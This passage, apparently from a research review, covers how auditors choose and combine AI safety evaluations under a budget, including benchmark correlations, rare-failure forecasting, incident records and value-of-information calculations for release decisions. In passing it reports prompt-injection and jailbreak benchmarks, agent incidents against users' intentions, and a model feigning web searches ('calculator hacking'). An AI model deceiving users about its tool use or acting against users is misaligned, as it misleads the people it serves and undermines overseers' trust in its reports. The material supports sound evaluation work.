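| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

They worried mainly about developers presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress, so they treated any correlation below 0.40 as low, including negative ones. An auditor looking for redundancy should ignore the sign. A correlation of −0.67 means capability accounts for about 45% of the variation in the sycophancy rankings, the same as a correlation of 0.67 would. By that standard, six of these nine tests overlap substantially with capability.

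Later work confirmed that many safety tests correlate with capability and found that safety tests often rank models differently from one another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) scored 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests that shared a label such as refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero with each other. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, was closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks.

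Refusal and over-refusal tests had a strong negative correlation, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. An auditor might still want both, since the over-refusal score could act as a suppressor variable, helping to distinguish a model that detects harmful requests from one that refuses indiscriminately.

Safety tests for agents seem to overlap even less. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared three on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The median correlation between the tests was 0.22. At that correlation, three tests are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

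Wang and colleagues then adjusted the correlations for capability, using scores on two knowledge tests: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with a test of whether models give harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safeguards. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The other adjusted correlations were too weak or uncertain to establish a link. Some agreement therefore remains after adjusting for capability, at least between tests of closely related behaviour.

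Their work also shows that correlations from a small sample of models can be misleading. With seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising danger and refusing to cause it. With 18 models, it was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An auditor who chose tests using correlations across a handful of frontier models could easily discard the wrong one.

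Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours overlapped much more, with an average correlation of 0.54. Their general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of capability, so capability accounts for about half of the factor's variance. If capability affects the behaviours only through this factor, removing capability's effect would lower the average correlation to roughly 0.35. The 37 tests would then be equivalent to 2.7 independent tests, up from 1.8.

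Petrova and Burden suggest that a few well-chosen behaviours might stand in for the rest. But self-preservation was the only behaviour in their data that did not rise with the general factor, so a shortened list could easily miss it. Their sample also had fewer models than behaviours, which makes the factor less certain.

### Tests that share a scorer

Scoring may explain part of the difference between the average of 0.54 and the median of 0.22. Petrova and Burden used the same language model to judge all 37 behaviours, while the three agent benchmarks came from different teams and used different scoring methods.

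Desai and colleagues tested for this effect by predicting the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple-choice questions, open answers marked against a fixed key, and open answers judged by a language model. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When they grouped the benchmarks into only two formats, with and without a language-model judge, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

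Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scoring. They collected 13 open models' answers to the prompts from five benchmarks of harmful answers, then rated all the answers with each benchmark's scorer. Changing the scorer typically moved the share of answers rated unsafe by 0.155 (a standard deviation), compared with 0.099 for changing the prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, but the researchers call the comparison suggestive because the sample was small. Individual differences could be much larger. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% of answers unsafe, while another rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

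This suggests that an auditor who has already paid for a model's answers might learn more from a second scorer than from another set of prompts marked by the first. Adding the scorer would be cheap because the auditor could reuse the answers, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did when they generated each answer once and used it with all five scorers. The second scorer would have to be good, though, because disagreement between scorers shows that at least one of them is wrong or is measuring something else, but not which one.

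### Predicting whole benchmarks from a few

If scores overlap this much, an auditor could run a few benchmarks and estimate the others. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) tested this on 11 collections of public scores. Each trial used the scores of past models to choose which benchmarks to run and to estimate the correlations among all the benchmarks. A linear regression then predicted the remaining scores of held-out models.

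Smola recommends a selection rule called facility location, which takes each benchmark's highest correlation with any member of the chosen set and sums these over all benchmarks. The total is submodular, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies. The table gives the results for five benchmarks. The typical error, measured in standard deviations of the scores, is the square root of the unexplained share of the variance.

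| Scores | Models | Benchmarks | R-squared, five chosen | Typical error | R-squared, five at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 263 | 56 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 118 | 114 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| BenchPress | 83 | 49 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

MMLU's 57 subjects are so alike that choosing among them at random does nearly as well as using a selection method. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) reports that four of the subjects predict the others with an R-squared above 0.9, but this similarity makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

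Of the four datasets, BenchPress is the closest to what an auditor would have. It contains scores that developers and researchers chose to publish, so about two-thirds of the entries are missing, and no selection method did significantly better than chance. The estimated correlations did not predict this poor performance. For a related method that maximises total explained variance, they implied an R-squared of 0.76, but the actual figure was −0.09, slightly worse than predicting the average score every time.

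Facility location also did better than two rules based on information. One chooses benchmarks that are hard to predict from those already chosen, the strategy that worked badly for Krause and Guestrin with temperature sensors. The other maximises the mutual information between the chosen and unchosen benchmarks. This second rule was significantly worse than facility location in 15 of 32 comparisons and never significantly better. Smola explains that it tends to pick a benchmark that the others predict well, even if that benchmark does little to predict them.

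Accounting for the number of questions in each subject made the largest difference on a tight budget. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, and Smola measured the budget in questions. With a budget of 1% of the questions, choosing subjects by gain per question gave an R-squared of 0.84. Choosing by gain alone until the budget ran out gave 0.37, well below the 0.71 from choosing subjects at random.

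Smola also tested selections on models that appeared later. Facility location still ranked at or near the top, though each of these tests used only one split between old and new models. The method has a more serious limit for safety work. When Smola left a group of benchmarks out of the selection process, the chosen set predicted that group no better than a random set did. A few capability benchmarks that predict other capability benchmarks well may therefore predict a safety test poorly.

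### Fewer questions from each benchmark

Another way to save money is to keep every benchmark but run only some of its questions or tasks. Hugging Face collected results for different kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Reduction | What stays nearly the same |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, a static benchmark | 100 to 200 times less computing | The ranking of models |
| MMLU, a static benchmark | 100 questions instead of 14,000 | The score, with about 2% error |
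| Agent benchmarks | 2 to 3.5 times fewer tasks | The ranking of models |
| Tests that involve training models | No general method | |

The MMLU result relies on item response theory, which assigns each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and estimates both from past answers. Researchers can then keep only the questions that best measure a model's ability. Sets of agent tasks are harder to shorten because each task requires a long run whose result can vary between attempts. A test that consists of training a model has few separate questions to leave out.

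The choice of questions may matter less than the prediction method. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, selected informative, non-redundant questions and used regression to predict the full score. Their method consistently beat earlier ones except when data was very scarce, as it is likely to be for an auditor of frontier models.

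Preserving a ranking or an average score is also much easier than detecting a rare, severe failure. Suppose a model gives a catastrophic answer to one question in 1,000. It would give about 14 such answers on a full set of 14,000 questions, but would have less than a 10% chance of giving even one on a set of 100. An error of 2 percentage points in the overall score is also 20 times the failure rate.

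The selection can make this worse. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies these methods to safety benchmarks and first discards questions on which past models hardly differ. A question that every past model handled safely doesn't help rank models, but a new model might be the first to fail it, and the shortened benchmark would miss that failure. The agent method in the table keeps tasks that between 30% and 70% of past attempts completed. This excludes tasks that almost no model could do, although success on one of them might be the first sign of a dangerous capability.

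### Dropping the hardest tasks

Evaluators who are short of money may drop the hardest tasks because they cost the most. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates what would happen if they did, using METR data on how long software tasks take people and how often AI systems complete them. In the simulation, a task that takes a person twice as long costs roughly twice as much to run, so the longest tasks use most of the budget. If an evaluation had equal numbers of tasks at six levels, each twice as expensive as the one before, dropping the top level would remove a sixth of the tasks and save about half the money.

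Bova assumed that AI ability, measured by the length of task a system can complete, doubles about every seven months. The danger threshold was a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about two weeks. A full evaluation at each date included tasks that the system would complete between 10% and 90% of the time. Under a smaller budget, evaluators dropped the hardest tasks until they could afford the rest.

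The effect depended on how the evaluators calculated the result. One method added up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. When the evaluators left out the hardest tasks, a system could not earn the points for them, so its score crossed the danger threshold late. The smaller the budget, the more likely the evaluators were to miss the crossing entirely during the simulated period, 2025 to 2030.

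The other method, which METR uses, fits an S-shaped curve to success rates and estimates the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. It showed no such delay even under large budget cuts, because the curve can extend beyond the tasks the evaluators ran. Bova therefore recommends using this method more widely where appropriate.

The simulation is better evidence against the weighted score than for the curve, because the simulated systems followed exactly the kind of curve that METR's method fits. Bova also gave every curve the same steepness, although steepness varied considerably in the real data. If a real system were unexpectedly good at very long tasks, a curve fitted to shorter ones would underestimate its ability, and the evaluators would have dropped the tasks that could have revealed the error.

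## What could stand in for the outcome?

The hospital researchers had data on 2,532 patients, about 400 of whom died. An AI auditor might have comparable test results for thirty past models, few or none of which have caused severe harm. To use cost-aware selection, the auditor probably has to replace severe harm as the outcome with something people can observe more often.

### Thirty models and a million sets

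Fouskakis and colleagues assumed that their patients were exchangeable and that future patients would come at random from the same population. Patients are exchangeable if their order and labels carry no information about their outcomes. For example, before anyone reads the charts, patient 17 is as likely to die as patient 2,000. Under these assumptions, a pattern found in past patients should hold for new ones.

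Frontier models are not exchangeable, because developers build them in sequence. A new model is usually more capable than its predecessors and may have tools they lacked. A regression can adjust for capability within the range of past models, but a forecast beyond that range is an extrapolation, and past data cannot show whether it is sound.

Thirty models would be too few even if they were exchangeable. If an auditor ran 20 tests on them and every result was random, a linear regression on the results would still explain 69% of the variation in the outcome on average (20 divided by 29). Cross-validation would reveal most of this overfitting, but not the chance gains from picking the best of the 1,048,576 possible sets of tests.

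A regression can't estimate what predicts disasters from a record that contains none, and such a record is also weak evidence that disasters are rare. If each model independently had a chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing none in thirty models would be (1 − p)³⁰. This is 5% when p is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only disaster rates above about one model in ten. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 independent models without a disaster.

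Models from one developer aren't independent, because they often share training data, methods and code, and one may be a further-trained version of another. A single flaw can therefore affect all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes if they share a developer or base architecture. Accurate models also made more of the same mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and by one measure all 17 were equivalent to fewer than three independent models.

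Taking only one model from each developer might not help much. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Their errors correlated at roughly 0.65 after adjustment for extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

These correlations are for answers to individual questions, and the correlation for severe harm could be higher or lower. But if thirty models provided only as much evidence as eight independent ones, a record with no disasters would still be consistent with a disaster rate as high as 31%.

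### The result of a more expensive test

One possible outcome is the result of a test that is too expensive to run on every model. The auditor would run it on some past models, then choose cheap tests that predict its result. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) did this in *PACE* for four agent benchmarks with 14 models. A full run of SWE-bench Verified cost about $595 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while questions from most of the 19 cheaper benchmarks cost less than two cents each.

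The cheap benchmarks contained nearly 60,000 questions, and a joint regression on all of them overfitted badly. The researchers instead scored each question separately, partly by how closely its results followed the models' ranking on the expensive benchmark, and kept 100 of them. Scoring questions separately can miss a suppressor, but 14 models are too few to identify one reliably.

When Song and colleagues left out each model in turn, their forecasts of its scores were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. The rank correlation between forecast and actual scores averaged 0.81, though it was only 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified. This is a good result for about a hundredth of the price, but 11 of the 14 models had at least one related model from the same developer in the sample. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was easier to predict when the data used to fit the regression included Opus 4.5. Song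 and colleagues warn that errors may be larger for a model with a different architecture or training method.

Cheap tests do not always work this well. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models and found that scores on long-text comprehension benchmarks correlated only weakly with agent performance, especially in coding and tool use.

The gap can be larger when the expensive test involves people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week uplift trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

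Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Even a trial with people had a different result when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

The laboratory trial is a noisy outcome because only nine people finished. In a pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An auditor who treated 1.4 as exact would be fitting the cheap tests partly to random variation.

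Uplift trials are also too rare to supply many outcomes. This one cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks used in between. At that rate, if each trial covered one model, 30 outcomes would take 15 years and cost $57 million. However, METR notes that most costs are fixed and that adding another model to a trial is straightforward.

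Cost-limited selection suits this substitute best, because the auditor doesn't have to put a dollar value on correctly forecasting another test's result. But the chosen tests will miss whatever the expensive test misses. METR points out that the trial covered only novices, so it would not show whether AI helps a team of experts design something new.

### Behaviour after release

Developers can count how often a released model misbehaves and compare the count with their forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an earlier model, stopped each one at a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user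 about tool use. After release, the researchers graded the new model's real conversations in the same way.

They compared this simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the older tests correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. The comparison covered only nine kinds of prohibited content, so both percentages are uncertain, but it is some of the most direct evidence on how well pre-release safety tests predict behaviour after release.

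Across three releases, the simulated and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as its predecessor worked about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

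The largest prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it has searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulation's software and the released product's, which they have since addressed.

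A good forecast requires recent conversations from the developer's private data, which an outside auditor may not have. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data. With WildChat, they also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less only 64% of the time.

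Rates after release suit cost-benefit selection, with either Lindley's rule or a payoff table. A release supplies outcomes for 20 behaviours instead of one, but they all come from a single model, so models are still in short supply. The OpenAI data also leave out business accounts, coding agents and API access. And the counts don't show what people do with the answers, which is where much of the harm from misuse would occur.

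### Failures too rare to see in testing

Even a large simulation can miss a rare failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically show no failure, but that this doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. At 95% confidence, a model with no failures in 2,000 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 0.15%. If people ran it a million times a day, it could fail up to 1,500 times a day.

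In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from runs without failures by estimating each query's probability of causing one. A language model's reply is partly random, so a query that usually produces a refusal may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful instructions. The researchers convert each query's probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

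For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of −log p has then fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps falling by that factor with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. An auditor could predict a serious problem from 1,000 queries that had all looked safe.

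Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. About 34% of the forecasts were too low. The researchers tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation and drew both sets of queries from the same source.

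Real users' queries may be harder to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to user prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the riskiest of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

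A small sample may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. A forecast line fitted to that sample then describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line, instead of changing the forecasting method. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

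Other methods estimate the chance of failure for one query at a time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as probable from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals. Even a harmless rewording of a query could also shift the probability by orders of magnitude, so a result for one wording is weak evidence about another.

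These estimates let an auditor use cost-benefit selection for a behaviour that nobody has yet seen, with the logarithm of its probability as the outcome. Squared error would be a poor loss function if underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily and still works if the forecast is exactly zero. But the auditor needs a source of realistic queries and must specify the behaviour first, so none of these methods would reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to measure.

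### Published incidents

Incident records describe actual misbehaviour and sometimes harm. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI labelled two of the newest cases critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. An auditor who used the record in the meantime would have counted those cases as safe.

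Many of these incidents also happened before release. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the first six cases under the new framework involved unreleased models in training and evaluation. Such incidents are useful evidence about what agents can do, but treating them as outcomes would mean using one set of test results to predict another.

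METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations and 21 from Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Only three came from OpenAI, all from one blog post. One Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, accounts for 13 of the 44. A regression on these counts would make Anthropic's models look especially dangerous, but the company may just have looked harder for incidents or published more of them. METR says it cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe incidents.

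Public databases have similar biases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definitions.

Small differences at each of these six steps multiply. If 70% of incidents involving a famous chatbot passed each step, about 12% would reach the database. If 50% of incidents involving an obscure chatbot passed each step, only 1.6% would reach it. The famous chatbot would appear more than seven times as dangerous even if both caused the same amount of harm.

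The gaps are systematic. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines 1,901 incidents and warns that reliance on media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and concludes that the records probably undercount slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. More data would not fix these biases, and a test that predicts recorded incidents might mainly predict which harms get publicity.

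Incident counts are therefore a poor basis for regression or cost-adjusted BIC, but they are more useful for checking coverage. An auditor could list the kinds of failure on record, judge which tests would have revealed each one, and look for a set of tests within budget that covers as many serious kinds as possible. Coverage is submodular because a second test that reveals the same failure adds nothing, so greedy selection has its usual guarantee. This method needs no estimate of how common each failure is, but it would miss any failure that has never happened or never been reported.

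### Risk models built on expert judgement

Even if a harm has never occurred, experts can estimate how a test result would change its probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried this for malware. The experts put the chance of creating it at 25% without AI and 30% to 35% with the models then available. They expected any model that reached the top of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, to give attackers meaningful help.

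*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extended the idea to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. The estimates depend on scores on Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench. Human experts made some of the estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants revise their answers after seeing the group's, and language models playing the role of experts made the others.

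The basic calculation multiplies four estimates. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 25% of attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. The expected damage is $25 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 32.5%, the expected damage rises to $32.5 million, and if it also attracts 50 more groups, to $48.75 million. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

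It is also hard to know how much to trust the experts. METR reports that most domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) had expected AI to help novices in the laboratory trial more than it did. A risk model based on their judgements would probably have overstated the danger. Experts simulated with language models are easy to add, but their mistakes are correlated. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones.

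A risk model is the only one of the four substitutes that directly links a test result to the size of a harm. It therefore suits cost-benefit selection with a payoff table and calculating the value of information. The auditor would also need to know how the test results overlap, which results from past models could help to show. A risk model misses any route to harm that the experts left out, and it cannot provide independent evidence that a test is useful, because the experts assumed the link between the test and the harm.

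Auditors could limit this problem by asking experts to judge only the links that nobody can measure. The auditors would use cheap tests to predict the result of an uplift trial, and experts would estimate what that result means for harm. Each new trial would then check the predictions made from the cheap tests. If the experts also recorded their own predictions of the trial's result beforehand, as they did for the laboratory trial, auditors would learn how far to trust the experts' estimates of harm.

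## Which tests would change a release decision?

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a test result before making it. Even a very accurate test has no value by this measure if the developer would make the same decision whatever the result. To calculate the value of a test, an auditor needs payoffs and probabilities, which experts can supply if there is no record of past disasters.

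### From accuracy to decisions

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the calculation for business problems such as whether to accept a shipment of parts. The decision-maker lists the available actions, the possible states of the world, the tests on offer and the results each test could give, then assigns payoffs and probabilities. For every possible result, they find the action that would be best after seeing it. The value of a test T is

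V(T) = E[highest expected payoff after seeing T's result] − highest expected payoff without T

Here E is the average over the possible results of T, weighted by how probable each result is before the test is run. Subtracting the test's price gives its net gain. The auditor looks for the set of tests with the highest net gain.

No test can be worth more than perfect information, which would reveal the true state before the decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend calculating this limit first, because doing so is usually easy and can immediately rule out tests that cost more than the limit.

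Forecasting is a special case in which the only action is to state a forecast. If the payoff falls as the squared error rises, a test is worth the reduction in expected squared error. Subtracting the test's price gives Lindley's rule. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a scientist who would make ten more observations to cut the squared error of an estimate by one unit. A release decision is less sensitive to test results than a forecast is, because a result matters only if it moves the probability of danger far enough to make a different action best.

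Some uncertainties are therefore worth much more to resolve than others. In *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard gave the example of a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The rival's range is only twice as wide, but knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost (27/96 against 1/96), because the company can use it to control whether it wins. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values.

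### An invented release decision

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model gains $10 million, releasing a dangerous one loses $200 million, and holding the model back gains nothing. These numbers are invented.

Without any tests, releasing the model has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the developer should hold it back. Release has a positive expected payoff only if the probability of danger p satisfies 10(1 − p) > 200p, or p < 1/21 (about 4.8%). Perfect information would be worth 9, because the developer could release the model in the 90% of cases where it is safe.

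Test A catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 900 would be safe and 100 dangerous, and A would clear 810 of the safe ones and 20 of the dangerous ones. A cleared model has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (20 out of 830), so the developer should release it. A flagged model has a 47% chance, so the developer should hold it. Releasing the cleared models gains 8,100 and loses 4,000, a net gain of 4,100 across 1,000 models, so A is worth 4.1 per decision.

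Test B is as accurate as test A. How much it adds to A depends on the joint error rates (how often both tests are wrong about the same model). The table is for a developer who releases a model only if it passes both tests, which is the best policy in each case shown.

| B's errors | Safe models cleared by both, per 1,000 | Dangerous models cleared by both, per 1,000 | Value of A and B | Added by B |
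|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of A's | 729 | 4 | 6.49 | 2.39 |
| Overlapping with A's | 769.5 | 10 | 5.70 | 1.60 |
| Identical to A's | 810 | 20 | 4.10 | 0 |

In the middle row, B misses half of the dangerous models that A misses and clears 95% of the safe models that A clears. If B costs 2, the auditor should buy it when its errors are independent of A's, but not in the other two cases.

The added value has a simple formula. If B misses a fraction m of the dangerous models that A misses, and clears a fraction s of the safe models that A clears, it adds

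4(1 − m) − 8.1(1 − s)

The first term is the harm avoided when B catches a dangerous model that A has cleared. The second is the gain lost when B flags a safe one. With B's individual accuracy fixed at 80% and 90%, B could add anything from 0 to 4. So an auditor who knows only each test's individual accuracy can't tell whether to buy both.

### Tests that are worthless alone

Now suppose the auditor can buy only weaker tests, which catch 50% of dangerous models and clear 90% of safe ones. After one such test clears the model, the chance of danger is still 5.8%, above the 4.8% limit. The developer would hold the model back whatever the result, so the test is worth 0.

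Two of these tests with independent errors are worth 2.29 together. Of the models that would pass both, 729 are safe and 25 are dangerous, so a model that passes both has a 3.3% chance of being dangerous. An auditor who bought one test at a time, stopping when no single test had any value, would buy neither. This is how a failure of submodularity can mislead greedy selection. One weak test is also worth buying alongside A, since it adds 1.19 to A's value if its errors are independent of A's.

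Howard and Matheson's book has a similar example about a chemical that might cause cancer. A regulator can permit, restrict or ban it, and is uncertain how carcinogenic it is and how much people are exposed to it. With no further information, the best choice is to restrict it, at an expected cost of $2.2 million. A laboratory test of how carcinogenic the chemical is would be worth $0.24 million. A test of exposure alone would be worth nothing, because the regulator would restrict the chemical whatever the result. Together the tests are worth $0.46 million, nearly twice as much as the laboratory test alone.

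In the same example, by contrast, perfect information is worth $1.1 million for carcinogenicity, $0.4 million for exposure and $1.38 million for both, which is less than the $1.5 million sum of the separate values. An auditor who assumed that the tests were perfect could therefore mistake two complementary tests for partial substitutes.

### Changing the stakes

A clear result justifies release only if

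(share of dangerous models cleared ÷ share of safe models cleared) × odds of danger < gain ÷ loss

With odds of 1 to 9, a gain of 10 and a loss of 200, the ratio in brackets must be below 0.45. It is 0.22 for A, 0.56 for one of the weak tests and 0.31 for two of them. If the loss were 1,000, the limit would fall to 0.09. A alone would not meet that limit, but A and B together would, with a ratio of 0.049, if their errors were independent. The next table shows how the value of testing changes with the loss.

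| Loss from releasing a dangerous model | Best decision without tests | Value of A | A and B, independent errors | A and B, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Release | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.20 |
| 200 | Hold | 4.10 | 6.49 | 5.70 |
| 400 | Hold | 0.10 | 5.69 | 3.70 |
| 1,000 | Hold | 0 | 3.29 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the loss is as high as 2,000, these two tests are worthless because they miss too many dangerous models to justify the risk of release. Perfect information would still be worth 9, so the auditor would need a better test. Otherwise, the developer should hold the model back without paying for either test.

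Tests also lose their value when the loss is very small. Suppose the developer would bear only 10 of the 200, and other people the rest. The developer would then find even a flagged model worth releasing, so A would be worth nothing to the developer. A would still be worth 4.1 to someone who counted everyone's losses.

The initial probability of danger has a similar effect. With a loss of 200, test A has value only if that probability is between 0.6% and 18.4%. Its value peaks at 6.7 when the probability is 1/21 (about 4.8%), where the developer would be indifferent between releasing and holding without the test.

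### Planning a set of tests

The first step is to list the decisions that the results could affect. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends doing this before developing any evaluation, and asking whether the results will determine the decision on their own or go to experts for further analysis. According to *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024), the value of an evaluation also depends on what the team can do afterwards, such as improving the system or changing where people use it.

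Adding a release option can change a test's value. Suppose the developer could also release the model only to vetted customers, gaining 4 if it is safe and losing 20 if it is dangerous. Without any tests, this option has an expected payoff of 1.6. With A, the developer would still release the model fully if it passed, for an expected payoff of 4.1, but A's value would fall to 2.5 because the expected payoff without it is now 1.6 instead of zero. An auditor who considered only full release and hold would overestimate A's value.

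Next, the auditor asks experts for the probability of danger, the payoffs and the error rates of each test. To estimate joint errors, the auditor can ask, "Of ten dangerous models that A clears, how many would B also clear?" This is probably easier to answer than a question about correlations. The auditor should ask separately about safe models. Experts might expect more shared errors between tests that use the same scorer or harness.

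Researchers could estimate some of these rates by training models to have a known dangerous tendency and running both tests on them. But with 50 such models, A would miss only about ten. If B missed five of those ten, the 95% interval for m would run from 19% to 81%, and if B missed two, from 3% to 56%. With the values of s from the earlier example and a price of 2, B is worth buying if m is 20% but not if it is 50%. Both intervals include 20% and 50%, so neither result would be enough to decide whether to buy B. Models trained to be dangerous may also be easier or harder to catch than ones that become dangerous by accident.

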